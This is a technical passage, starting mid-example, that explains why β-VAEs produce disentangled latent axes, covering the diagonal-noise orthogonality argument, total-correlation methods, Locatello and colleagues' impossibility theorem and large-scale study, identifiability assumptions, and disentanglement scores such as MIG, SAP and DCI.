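(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

The column for x is (4, −3, 5), with squared length 50, and the column for y is (1, 1, −1), with squared length 3. The noise error is therefore 50σ_x² + 3σ_y². It is smallest when σ_x² is 3/50 of σ_y², so x has much more precision than y. The minimum error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5, times a factor that depends only on C.

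If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. Their sum is still 53, as it is after any rotation, but the product has gone up from 150 to 686. The minimum error is now 52.4 times the same factor, more than twice as high, because both dimensions now matter about equally and neither can safely be noisy. (The paper prints the common factor as e^(−C). Its own constraint gives e^(−C/2), but the comparison is the same either way.)

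The original axes are not quite the best ones, though, because the two columns have a dot product of −4 and so are not orthogonal. The columns span a parallelogram whose area stays the same when the latent axes rotate. The product of the column lengths is at least this area, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal. Here the squared area is 50 × 3 − 4² = 134, so the minimum error is 2√134, or about 23.2. Rotating the axes by about 5 degrees achieves this minimum.

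| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Minimum noise error |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 50 and 3 | 24.5 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Turned by about 5 degrees, columns orthogonal | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2 |

In the same example, suppose training can choose the noise levels freely instead of working to a fixed budget, and the decoder's own noise has a fixed variance s. Each σ_j² then settles at βs/‖c_j‖², and the noise error is the same for every rotation. Rotations differ only in the KL term, which is ½ ln(686/134), or 0.82 nats, higher for the 45-degree code than for the best one. The objective multiplies the KL term by β, so the penalty for the 45-degree code is 0.82 nats at β = 1 and about 3.3 nats at β = 4, as long as both dimensions stay active and their noise stays small. This is a reason to expect alignment to improve as β increases, until dimensions begin to collapse.

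The theorem extends the example to any number of dimensions and to nonlinear decoders. At every minimum of the noise problem, the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal at every image, and there are no worse local minima where training could get stuck. However, the proof assumes the axes can rotate separately at each image, while a real decoder has a single set of weights for all images. It also minimises the sum of the logarithms of the noise errors, whereas training minimises the errors themselves. Rolínek and colleagues show that the result still holds without the logarithm when each image has its own fixed precision budget.

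Principal component analysis also picks orthogonal directions in data space, in order of variance. A linear VAE with a diagonal encoder finds the same directions, and a nonlinear one does something similar near each image. "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)" calls this accidental because people made the encoder diagonal for convenience.

### Taking the diagonal restriction away

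If independent noise is responsible, a β-VAE with correlated noise should lose its alignment. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites with five latent dimensions and β = 4. They gave one β-VAE a full covariance matrix and compared it with the usual diagonal β-VAE, an ordinary VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which has no noise.

Their disentanglement score measures how well the best latent dimension predicts a factor, subtracts how well the second-best does, and averages the difference over factors. A score of 1 means each factor has one dimension to itself. They also measured how far the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were from orthogonal, where 0 means they are perfectly orthogonal.

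| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal noise | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE, diagonal noise | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

With correlated noise, the β-VAE gets about the same disentanglement score as a plain autoencoder, and its decoder's columns are barely more orthogonal than a random decoder's. The diagonal version, whose noise is uncorrelated, has the same KL weight, so β by itself does not align the axes. Among restarts of the diagonal β-VAE, runs with more orthogonal columns also tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

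Even on a dataset of simple white shapes, the score of 0.33 is far below 1, so the mechanism falls well short of giving each property its own dimension. It works almost perfectly only in the setting closest to the theory, where the data were points in a rectangle, placed in three dimensions by a linear map. There the β-VAE scored 0.99 and the full-covariance version 0.71. When a small random network mapped the points nonlinearly into six dimensions, the scores fell to 0.73 and 0.42. On MNIST, the ordinary VAE's distance from orthogonality was 1.59, compared with 2.11 for a random decoder, so training moved the columns only part of the way toward orthogonality.

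Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, repeated the comparison on dSprites with ten latent dimensions, a range of β values and five runs for each. Disentanglement broadly rose with β when the noise was diagonal, but showed no clear trend with full covariance.

The evidence on β is mixed. Mathieu and colleagues also trained networks on dSprites, 100 for each setting, and found no gain from raising β with the standard prior. With so many networks, chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Differences in the range of β, the network or the score, which was Kim and Mnih's, may explain it. Changing the prior did help. Giving each dimension of the prior its own variance, which also breaks the rotational symmetry, improved the scores at the same reconstruction error, and learning the variances during training improved them further. Independent heavy-tailed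 priors also helped. These results fit the general account that something has to single out the axes, but they don't settle how much a higher β adds.

### Curved decoders

A real decoder bends, so its columns change from one code to the next. Two later analyses deal with this more directly.

*Embrace the Gap* (2022) analyses the gap between the VAE's objective and log p(x). Its main theorem covers decoders with very little noise, paired with the best encoder that the diagonal restriction allows. In that limit, the objective tends to log p(x) minus a penalty for columns that are not orthogonal. The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the product of the column lengths to the volume the columns span. For the example decoder turned by 45 degrees, the penalty is again 0.82 nats. Since log p(x) is the same for all rotations, only the gap determines the axes, although it is usually regarded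 as a defect of the method. However, a high β acts like large decoder noise, so the theorem describes low-β models better than the high-β models people train for disentanglement.

Allen starts from an exact formula for the best noise covariance Σ for an image x:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

Here d(z) is the decoder's output, J is its Jacobian, H contains its second derivatives, and E averages over the sampled codes for that image. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between different columns of J, so they are zero when the columns are orthogonal. The term with H measures the decoder's curvature, weighted by the reconstruction error. An encoder with diagonal noise can reach the optimum only if the right-hand side is diagonal, so the objective favors decoders that make it diagonal.

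The formula also shows how the effect can fail. It constrains only an average over nearby codes, so individual codes can violate the constraint. The two terms inside the average can both have off-diagonal entries that cancel out. The formula applies only where the encoder places codes. Allen suggests that these exceptions may be why some training runs disentangle and others do not.

Orthogonal columns turn out not to be enough anyway. Allen defines disentanglement through the probability density over decoded images, which should split into independent one-dimensional pieces, with one latent dimension controlling each. This happens exactly when two conditions hold:

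- The latent axes produce orthogonal changes in the image.
- The size of the change along one axis does not depend on the values of the other dimensions.

A code for Burgess and colleagues' white blob could store its distance from the centre of the canvas and its angle around the centre, instead of its horizontal and vertical position. Moving outwards and moving around the circle are always at right angles, so this code has orthogonal columns. But one degree of angle moves the blob much further near the edge than near the centre, which violates the second condition.

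In Allen's dSprites networks, the JᵀJ term was clearly closer to diagonal than the curvature term. Orthogonality therefore has better empirical support than the second condition, which depends on the curvature term.

The analysis suggests another reason β matters. A higher β widens the encoder's noise, so the average in the formula covers more of the latent space, and the regions belonging to neighbouring images overlap. Constraints that would otherwise apply separately in each region then have to hold jointly. In a test on dSprites, Allen gradually reduced β from 1 to 0.001 during training. The final models had sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement, whereas training with a constant β sacrificed one or the other. Burgess and colleagues' rising capacity target works in a similar way.

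### Penalising dependence directly

A rival explanation credits independence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into three parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) || ∏_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) || p(z_j))

Here q(z) is the distribution of sampled codes across the whole dataset, and q(z_j) is the distribution of one dimension on its own. The proof just adds and subtracts the logarithms of q(z) and of the product of the q(z_j), then regroups. The three parts are:

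- **Information**, I(x; z), which is how much the code reveals about which image it came from.
- **Total correlation**, which is zero only if the dimensions are independent across the dataset.
- **Per-dimension mismatch**, which is how far each dimension's own distribution is from a standard Gaussian.

Chen and colleagues argue that β-VAE succeeds because it penalises total correlation, and that the extra penalty on information is a harmful side effect. Suppose, for example, the sampled codes form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, with a variance of 1 in each dimension and a correlation of 0.6 between them. The total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.6²), or 0.22 nats, and the mismatch between each coordinate's distribution and the prior is zero. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. The total correlation falls to zero, but the mismatch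 rises to 0.22 nats. Their sum is unchanged, so multiplying the whole KL term by β does not favour either set of axes. An extra weight on total correlation alone would favour the uncorrelated axes.

β-TCVAE, from the same paper, applies β only to the total correlation and leaves the other two parts with a weight of 1. FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih developed independently, subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ, so a β-TCVAE with β = 6 corresponds to a FactorVAE with γ = 5.

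The total correlation is difficult to estimate because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. Chen and colleagues estimate the total correlation from each small training batch with a weighted formula, which introduces some bias. Kim and Mnih train an additional network, the discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. They make the shuffled codes by permuting each latent dimension separately across a batch, which removes any dependence between dimensions and keeps each dimension's own distribution. The easier it is to tell the two apart, the higher the total correlation. In their experiments, the discriminator consistently underestimated the true value, but the true value still fell during training.

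Both methods improve on β-VAE. On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's score, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D, the best mean scores were similar, but FactorVAE reconstructed the images slightly better. Chen and colleagues report that β-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods they compared, although the lower half of its runs could still do poorly. On images of chairs, it learned dimensions for material and for the rotation of a swivel base, which β-VAE had missed. Encoding such subtle properties takes extra information, which β-TCVAE penalizes less than β-VAE does.

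A low total correlation doesn't guarantee that each latent dimension encodes a separate property. If all dimensions but one collapse, total correlation is zero even if the remaining dimension mixes several properties. If the codes follow an exact standard Gaussian distribution, total correlation is zero for every rotation of the axes, so penalizing it more heavily can't favor the axes that match the properties.

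### Independence or orthogonality?

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, compare the two explanations using normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that map data to codes following a simple distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. They point out that flows have the same total correlation term in their training loss. Ordinary flows lack the diagonal encoder, however, and do not produce disentangled codes, so pressure towards independence cannot be the whole explanation.

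Their experiment on VAEs keeps the β-VAE's objective and architecture and replaces the diagonal Gaussian in the encoder with a flow, which can give the noise almost any shape. If independence were what mattered, this should help, because a flexible encoder can match the independent prior more closely. Instead, all five disentanglement scores fell on both datasets, averaged over ten seeds. On one common score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far each dimension specialises in one factor, the results were:

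| Model | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| FactorVAE | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE with a flow encoder | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Replacing a Gaussian with a flow changes more than the orthogonality of the columns, so this test isolates the effect of orthogonality less well than Rolínek and colleagues' full-covariance control. But the results of the two tests agree, and the drop on Shapes3D is large. Independence also seems to matter, since FactorVAE and β-TCVAE both have higher means than β-VAE in the table, though scores vary enough across seeds that the size of the advantage is uncertain.

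Simon and colleagues then tested the converse by adding a penalty for non-orthogonal columns to flows. They trained 720 models, with and without the penalty, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The ordinary flows fitted the data but failed to recover the factors, while many of the penalised ones recovered them almost perfectly. The researchers had generated the data with orthogonal columns, so the penalty matched the true structure by design. Without such an assumption, unlabelled data are not guaranteed to determine the factors.

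The two accounts are compatible. The prior encourages dimensions that are independent across the dataset, and the diagonal noise encourages dimensions that change each image in orthogonal ways. A β-VAE has both, but the control experiments suggest that its axes would not line up with separate properties without the noise.

### Orthogonal changes and named properties

Neither pressure refers to anything a person would recognise as a concept. Independent noise favours latent directions that change the reconstructed pixels by unequal amounts and in orthogonal ways. Position and scale in dSprites fit this description fairly well, because moving a heart and enlarging it produce different patterns of changed pixels, and the movement matters more for the reconstruction.

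The mechanism mixes true factors when their columns are not at right angles. In Rolínek and colleagues' example, the columns for x and y were slightly off a right angle, so the best code turned the axes 5 degrees away from the factors. The mixing can be much worse. If two independent standard Gaussian factors have columns with squared lengths of 10 and 8 and a dot product of 4, the same calculation puts the best axes 38 degrees away from the factors, close to the maximum of 45 degrees. A smile and a change of age could easily overlap like this in a photograph, because both alter the cheeks and the corners of the mouth.

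Chen and colleagues trained a β-TCVAE on CelebA face images and counted 15 attributes that it had learned without labels, including skin colour, face width and a fringe swept to the side. But some of these attributes share a latent dimension. One dimension adds a moustache in one direction and glasses in the other, and another adds a smile in one direction and a shadow in the other.

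## Can unlabelled data determine the right axes?

Without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data can determine the right axes. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that for any set of independent generative factors, there is a second set that thoroughly mixes the first and would have produced exactly the same images. The proof doesn't show how often β-VAEs find the right axes on actual datasets, so they also trained more than 12,000 models. Other papers have since shown which extra assumptions would determine the axes, but an ordinary β-VAE trained on ordinary data satisfies them partly at best.

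### Two sets of factors, one set of images

Take d generative factors z = (z_1, …, z_d), with d at least 2, and suppose they are independent, so that their joint density is the product of the separate densities p(z_i). The theorem is that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the factors' range of values onto itself, with two properties:

- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u, so the new factors f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones.
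- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, so every new factor depends on every old one.

If the white blob's positions x and y are independent standard Gaussians, so are its coordinates u and v on axes rotated by 45 degrees. One program could sample x and y and paint the blob there. Another could sample u and v, convert them to x and y, and then paint the blob. Both programs produce the same images with the same probabilities.

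If the positions fill a square evenly, a plain rotation gives the game away, because u and v are then no longer independent. Locatello and colleagues get around this by way of a Gaussian:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values.
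4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

In symbols, f = g⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ h ∘ g, where g is step 1, h is step 2 and A is the rotation. Any orthogonal matrix without zero entries will do for A, and there are infinitely many of those. With a turn of 45 degrees and positions between 0 and 1, four blobs come out as follows:

| Old factors (x, y) | Gaussian values | After the turn | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
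| (0.7, 0.9) | (0.52, 1.28) | (1.28, 0.54) | (0.90, 0.70) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.7, 0.5) | (0.52, 0) | (0.37, −0.37) | (0.64, 0.36) |

From the first row to the second, the blob moves only to the right, but both new factors change. Across the whole dataset, the new factors are still independent and fill the square evenly, just as x and y do.

### What follows from the theorem

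Suppose a trained β-VAE has one dimension for x and another for y. This code is perfectly disentangled if x and y are the real factors, but entangled if the real factors are the ones in the last column. Training depends only on the images, so it would produce the same network in both cases, and no test that uses only the images could distinguish them.

More unlabelled images don't help determine the right axes. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier is consistent as the data grow without limit. Research on nonlinear independent component analysis had reached a similar result in 1999. The main novelty of the 2019 theorem is an explicit construction of alternative latent dimensions that each depend on all the original ones.

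Finding the right axes from unlabelled data therefore requires two kinds of assumption: the model must favour some solutions over others, and the data's true factors must be among the favoured solutions. The β-VAE's diagonal encoder supplies the first kind, as Allen explains for the linear case in *Disentangling Disentanglement* (2024). It cannot supply the second, which depends on the data, for example on whether a smile and a change of age alter a photograph of a face in orthogonal ways.

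The theorem does not rule out disentangling in practice, because it covers arbitrary generators, including very contrived ones. The alternative generator in the blob example is contrived, since one of its dials moves the blob along a curve at a speed that depends on the other dial's setting. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. How far existing models exploit it is an empirical question.

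### The 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, Burgess and colleagues' rising capacity target, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises covariance between latent dimensions. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths (for β-VAE, β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16) with 50 seeds on each of seven datasets, for a total of 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. All used the same convolutional architecture with ten latent dimensions.

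The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB (images of toys) and three altered versions of dSprites, with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The study used six disentanglement scores, all of which can be computed only when the true factors are known.

Locatello and colleagues fitted a regression for each dataset and disentanglement score. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and regularization strength together explained 59%. They attribute the other 41% to the random seed. Because of the seed, a model with a poor regularization strength often scored higher than one with a good strength. The score ranges of the six methods overlapped heavily and none was consistently best, which makes the advantages that Kim and Mnih, and Chen and colleagues, reported for their own methods look less general.

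These shares pool six methods, so they don't give the effect of β within β-VAE. They also depend on which strengths the experimenters chose. A range up to β = 256, as in Vu and colleagues' experiments, would probably have given the strength a larger share, if only because very high values collapse the code.

A year later, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) expanded the study to more than 14,000 models. It added the real photographs of MPI3D and a seventh score, the interventional robustness score, which measures how much a code moves when other factors change. Its text repeats the earlier figures of 37% and 59%, but its detailed results average about 43% and 64%. Leaving out the new dataset and score reproduces the earlier figures, so the 37% and 59% appear to be carried over from 2019. Most of the increase comes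 from the new score, for which the method alone explains about 70% of the variance. For the six original scores, the seed still accounts for roughly 40%.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For Higgins and colleagues' image-pair test, method and strength together explain 64% of the variance on dSprites, 93% on the *Scream* version and only 5% on Cars3D.

### Choosing a model without labels

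If the seed matters this much, a user needs a way to recognise a good run. Labels for the true factors make this easy, but using them means the learning is no longer unsupervised. Locatello and colleagues tried three ways of identifying good runs without labels.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) found no regularization strength that was reliably good across datasets. It also tested whether quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term, the overall objective and the total correlation, could predict the disentanglement scores. Some correlations appeared, but with no clear pattern.

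The third idea was to find a good setting on a dataset with labels, such as dSprites, and reuse it on one without. In each of 10,000 trials, the study picked a seed, a dataset and a score at random and found the method and strength that did best. It then compared a model with that setting but a different random seed against a model chosen at random. The table gives the share of trials in which the model with the chosen setting did at least as well. Choosing the setting at random would give about 50%.

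| Where the setting was tested | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The top row is close to a ceiling for this approach because it uses labels from the same dataset, yet a random model still does better about one time in five. On a new dataset, most of the advantage disappears. Good settings carried over consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version, which are nearly the same data. Even with a perfect setting, the user would have no way to rank the 50 seeds. Locatello and colleagues mention one possible solution, a heuristic that looks for settings whose results are stable.

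The study tested models under fairly favourable conditions, with few, independent and evenly distributed factors and mostly synthetic images. It did not vary the architecture or the number of latent dimensions, so a different network might do better. But a user without labels would then have even more settings to choose from.

### Uncorrelated samples, correlated means

Several of these methods try to make the latent dimensions independent across the dataset. To check whether they succeed, Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian to the codes and computed its total correlation. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a higher β lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes, as intended. But it substantially raised the total correlation of the mean codes, which are the ones people score and interpret.

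Neither study gives a reason, but the way the encoder adds noise accounts for at least part of it. The noise is independent across dimensions, so it adds to each dimension's variance and leaves the covariance between dimensions alone:

Var(z_i) = Var(μ_i) + E[σ_i²], and Cov(z_i, z_j) = Cov(μ_i, μ_j) for i ≠ j

Suppose two dimensions of the sampled code each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.05, so their correlation is also a negligible 0.05. If β is low and the means account for 0.9 of each variance, the correlation between the means is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. If β is high and the means account for only 0.1, it is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The total correlation of the sampled codes is about 0.001 nats in both cases, but that of the mean codes is 0.0015 nats when β is low and 0.14 nats when β is high.

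Noise can hide a dependence between dimensions that reappears once the noise is removed. A person who reads two dimensions of the mean code as separate properties may therefore be looking at the same property twice. How serious this is depends on which dimensions are involved. Correlation ignores scale, so a nearly collapsed dimension whose mean varies slightly with that of an active one counts as much as two active dimensions that overlap. It would be sensible to discard the collapsed dimensions before checking the correlations among the remaining means.

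The exception in the study was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises covariance in the mean code directly and kept that code's total correlation low. DIP-VAE-II applies the penalty to the sampled code, and the dimensions of its mean code were uncorrelated on Shapes3D but not on dSprites or MPI3D.

### Do higher scores help with later tasks?

People also want disentangled codes because they expect them to make other learning problems easier. Locatello and colleagues ran a simple test of this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the mean code. On the dSprites variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D, models with higher disentanglement scores gave more accurate classifiers. On Cars3D the link was weak or absent. Where the link does hold, it may be because a code can raise some scores by containing more information, however that information is arranged.

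Locatello et al. also tested whether disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples, by dividing its accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled models did not reliably have a higher ratio. This evidence against a benefit is weakened by the fact that few of the models were well disentangled, and that separate dimensions help little on a task that needs all the factors at once.

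The 2019 paper added that its authors knew of no compelling demonstration that disentangled codes were useful. By 2020 they had softened this claim, citing evidence that such codes help with fairness and with abstract visual reasoning, where the task depends on how the code arranges its information. Neither study tested whether people find the codes easier to understand.

### Adding assumptions about distance

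The replies to the theorem don't refute it. Each one restricts the generators or adds information, which is what the theorem says is necessary.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume local isometry, which means that a small step in the factors changes the image by a distance equal to the step's length, whatever the direction and starting point. The Jacobian J of the map from factors to images then satisfies JᵀJ = I everywhere, so its columns are orthogonal and have length 1. They also assume that the factors are not Gaussian.

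The blob table shows how this helps. Moving the blob right by 0.2 along the middle of the canvas, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.5), moves the new factors a distance of 0.20. The same move near the top moves them only 0.14. If equal steps in x change the image equally, equal steps in the new factors cannot also do so, so the assumption rules out the new factors.

Local isometry still allows a rotation, which preserves all distances. The second assumption resolves this ambiguity, because linear independent component analysis can find the right rotation when the factors are not Gaussian.

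The proof concerns a procedure that combines these two steps. Hessian eigenmaps, an older method, runs a principal component analysis on each image's nearest neighbours and joins the results into one map, which recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. Independent component analysis then finds the axes. With unlimited data, the procedure recovers the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Because this rescaling is allowed, the factors don't have to be isometric in their original units.

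Horan and colleagues tested the procedure on eight families of realistic images from the generator StyleGAN2, each with two known factors, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. The procedure worked on all eight families. On one cat family, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for a standard autoencoder. The test images may favour the procedure, because StyleGAN2's training includes a term that encourages images to change smoothly and evenly with its internal code. The comparison also provides little evidence about β-VAEs, because the only VAE included failed to learn a usable two-dimensional code, presumably through posterior collapse.

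An ordinary β-VAE does not meet these conditions. Its objective does not make the columns of the decoder's Jacobian equally long, and its prior pulls the codes towards a Gaussian, the one distribution that leaves the rotation of the axes undetermined. Horan and colleagues list some simple kinds of data that provably do meet the conditions, such as images of a simple black object moving across a white background or of a cartoon face with movable eyebrows and lips.

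They count dSprites among the suitable datasets because its objects move and rotate, but the objects also vary in size. Moving a large heart by one pixel changes more of the image than moving a small one, and rescaling position and size separately cannot correct for that. Shape is also a problem because it takes only three separate values, while the proof requires factors that vary over a connected range.

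### Adding assumptions about direction

Simon and colleagues drop the requirement of equal lengths and keep the orthogonal columns, in the same 2026 paper that compared flows with VAEs. They prove that the factors are identifiable, meaning determined up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, if one of two further conditions holds:

- The factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.
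- The factors vary over bounded ranges and every combination of their values can occur, even if some combinations are rare.

The second condition has the advantage of allowing dependent factors. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is still possible. The condition also excludes some codes that orthogonality alone would allow. The position of a ball on a square field could be given as (x, y) or as a distance and an angle from the centre, and both descriptions have orthogonal columns. Every combination of x and y occurs, but not every combination of distance and angle, because the ball can be as far from the centre as a corner only at four angles. On a round field, x and y would fail the same test, although a person might find them just as natural.

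The proof needs more assumptions than the short statement suggests. The map from factors to images must be real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and one-to-one, and it must stay well behaved as factors approach the ends of their ranges. If the directions of change turn from place to place, that turning must already be visible when the factors vary one at a time. Simon and colleagues describe orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful concept, not as something to verify in a dataset. On that reading, the theorem shows that concepts of this kind are recoverable, but leaves open whether the properties people have names for are of this kind.

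A β-VAE comes closer to meeting these conditions than to achieving local isometry, because its diagonal noise pushes the columns towards orthogonality. Rolínek and colleagues' measurements on dSprites showed that this effect is only partial. The Gaussian prior is not in itself an obstacle, because the condition applies to the true factors, and Simon and colleagues' flows also start from a Gaussian.

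The dSprites dataset contains every combination of its factors, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the map from factors to images is not one-to-one. In photographs of faces, some combinations are rare, such as a small child with a moustache, and many facial properties change the same pixels.

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) places orthogonal columns within a broader family of conditions on the generator, some of which also identify factors without assuming that they are independent. This gives researchers more assumptions to choose from, but they still have to pick one that is true of the data.

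### Adding information

Another solution is to observe something besides the images, such as a class label or a time index. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020) that such an auxiliary variable can make the factors identifiable. The factors must be independent given the variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways.

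A two-group example shows why this helps. In group A, x and y are independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the data can't distinguish the code (x, y) from (u, v). In group B, x has variance 4 and y still has variance 1. U and v now have a correlation of −0.6, while x and y remain independent, which identifies x and y as the right pair. This evidence is much harder to use when the groups are pooled and unlabelled. The full theorem must also rule out nonlinear mixtures, which requires more variation than two groups provide.

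An ordinary β-VAE cannot use such a variable because its prior is the same for every image, so users would have to make the prior depend on the variable. Many real datasets do record something suitable, such as the date or the scanner, but it has to affect the factors in the right way. On dSprites, for example, knowing the shape would not help a model find the axes for position, since hearts and squares are spread over the canvas identically.

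Labelling the factors themselves in a few images is more direct, because it specifies which factors are meant. If the labels are used only to choose among trained models, the β-VAE itself doesn't need to change. Locatello and colleagues suggest that 100 labelled images may be enough for this in practice, although the scores are noticeably less stable than with 10,000. This is probably the most practical remedy for someone who already has 50 trained models, but it can't help if none of them is good.

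Pairs of images can help even without labels. Suppose someone knows that the first two blobs in the table differ in a single factor. Only x changes between them, which is consistent with the code (x, y), but both of the new factors change, so they cannot be the real ones. Video provides pairs of roughly this kind, since only a few things usually change between neighbouring frames. A β-VAE trained on the same frames one at a time, in shuffled order, does not use this information.

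## How is a match with known factors scored, and when do the scores mislead?

The common scores all compare latent dimensions with the true factor values. Some are high when each factor is encoded in only one dimension and others when each dimension responds to only one factor, so a code can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. With few samples, some scores are high even when the latent values are random numbers.

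Most scores take two steps to compute. The first step builds a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor, where each cell shows how strongly the two are related. The second step reduces the table to one number. In the formulas below, the dimensions are z_1 to z_d and the factors are v_1 to v_K.

### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) in the paper that introduced β-TCVAE. Its table holds the mutual information I(z_j; v_k), the number of bits that z_j reveals about v_k. For each factor, MIG takes the most informative dimension, a, subtracts the runner-up, b, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v_k), the number of bits needed to specify the factor completely:

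MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Suppose a blob's horizontal position x and vertical position y each take four equally likely values, 0 to 3, so each factor has an entropy of 2 bits. In a code aligned with the factors, one dimension carries 1.6 bits about x and 0.1 bits about y, and the other carries 0.1 bits about x and 1.6 bits about y. The gap for each factor is (1.6 − 0.1)/2, so MIG is 0.75. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from missing information rather than mixing. If each dimension carried information about only one factor, MIG would still be only 0.8, because the best dimension for each factor lacks 0.4 of the 2 bits. A high β can therefore lower MIG by removing information, even if each surviving dimension still encodes only one factor.

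If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the two dimensions store x + y and y − x. The sum provides some information about x. A sum of 0 means that x is 0, while a sum of 3 leaves all four values possible. On average, the sum carries 0.66 bits about x, and every other pairing of dimension and factor has the same value. The gap is therefore zero, and so is MIG, although a linear probe still recovers both factors perfectly.

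Chen and colleagues subtract the runner-up to penalise rotated codes, but the subtraction does not penalise a single dimension that mixes several factors. Suppose a code's first dimension is 4x + y and its second has collapsed. The first dimension takes a different value for each of the blob's 16 positions, so it carries all 2 bits about x and all 2 bits about y. The second carries no information about either, so MIG is 1, the highest possible score.

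### SAP and DCI

SAP (separated attribute predictability) is also a gap between the two best dimensions, but its table holds predictability instead of information. For a continuous factor, each cell is the R² of a straight-line fit that predicts the factor from one dimension. R² is the share of the factor's variance that the prediction explains. If S_ka and S_kb are the best and second-best values for factor k, then

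SAP = (1/K) Σ_k (S_ka − S_kb)

In the 45-degree code, each dimension explains half the variance of each factor, so SAP is zero. Like MIG, SAP tests for one dimension per factor.

DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, keeps the two demands apart. A probe learns to predict each factor from the whole code, and the table records how important each dimension was for each prediction, R_jk. Dividing a dimension's row by its total gives shares p_jk that add up to 1. The dimension's disentanglement is

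D_j = 1 + Σ_k p_jk log_K p_jk

The score D_j is 1 if dimension j matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall disentanglement score is the average of the D_j, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so collapsed dimensions hardly count. Completeness is calculated with the same formula on the columns, using logarithms to base d, and is high when each factor depends on one dimension. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy.

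Locatello and colleagues tested a variant that uses mutual information as the measure of importance. With this variant, the aligned code's shares are 1.6/1.7 and 0.1/1.7, so its disentanglement and completeness are both 0.68. Both are zero for the 45-degree code. The code that packs both factors into one dimension has a completeness of 1 and a disentanglement of 0, which correctly identifies the fault that MIG missed.

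### The FactorVAE score and the case it repaired

Kim and Mnih devised the FactorVAE score because the original β-VAE metric can give 100% to a code that has lost one of the factors, as it did for a β-VAE of theirs that captured position and scale but ignored orientation. The new score works as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random and generate a batch of images that share its value, with all other factors varying.
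2. Encode the images and divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the dimension with the lowest variance in the batch. It casts one vote for the factor that was held fixed.
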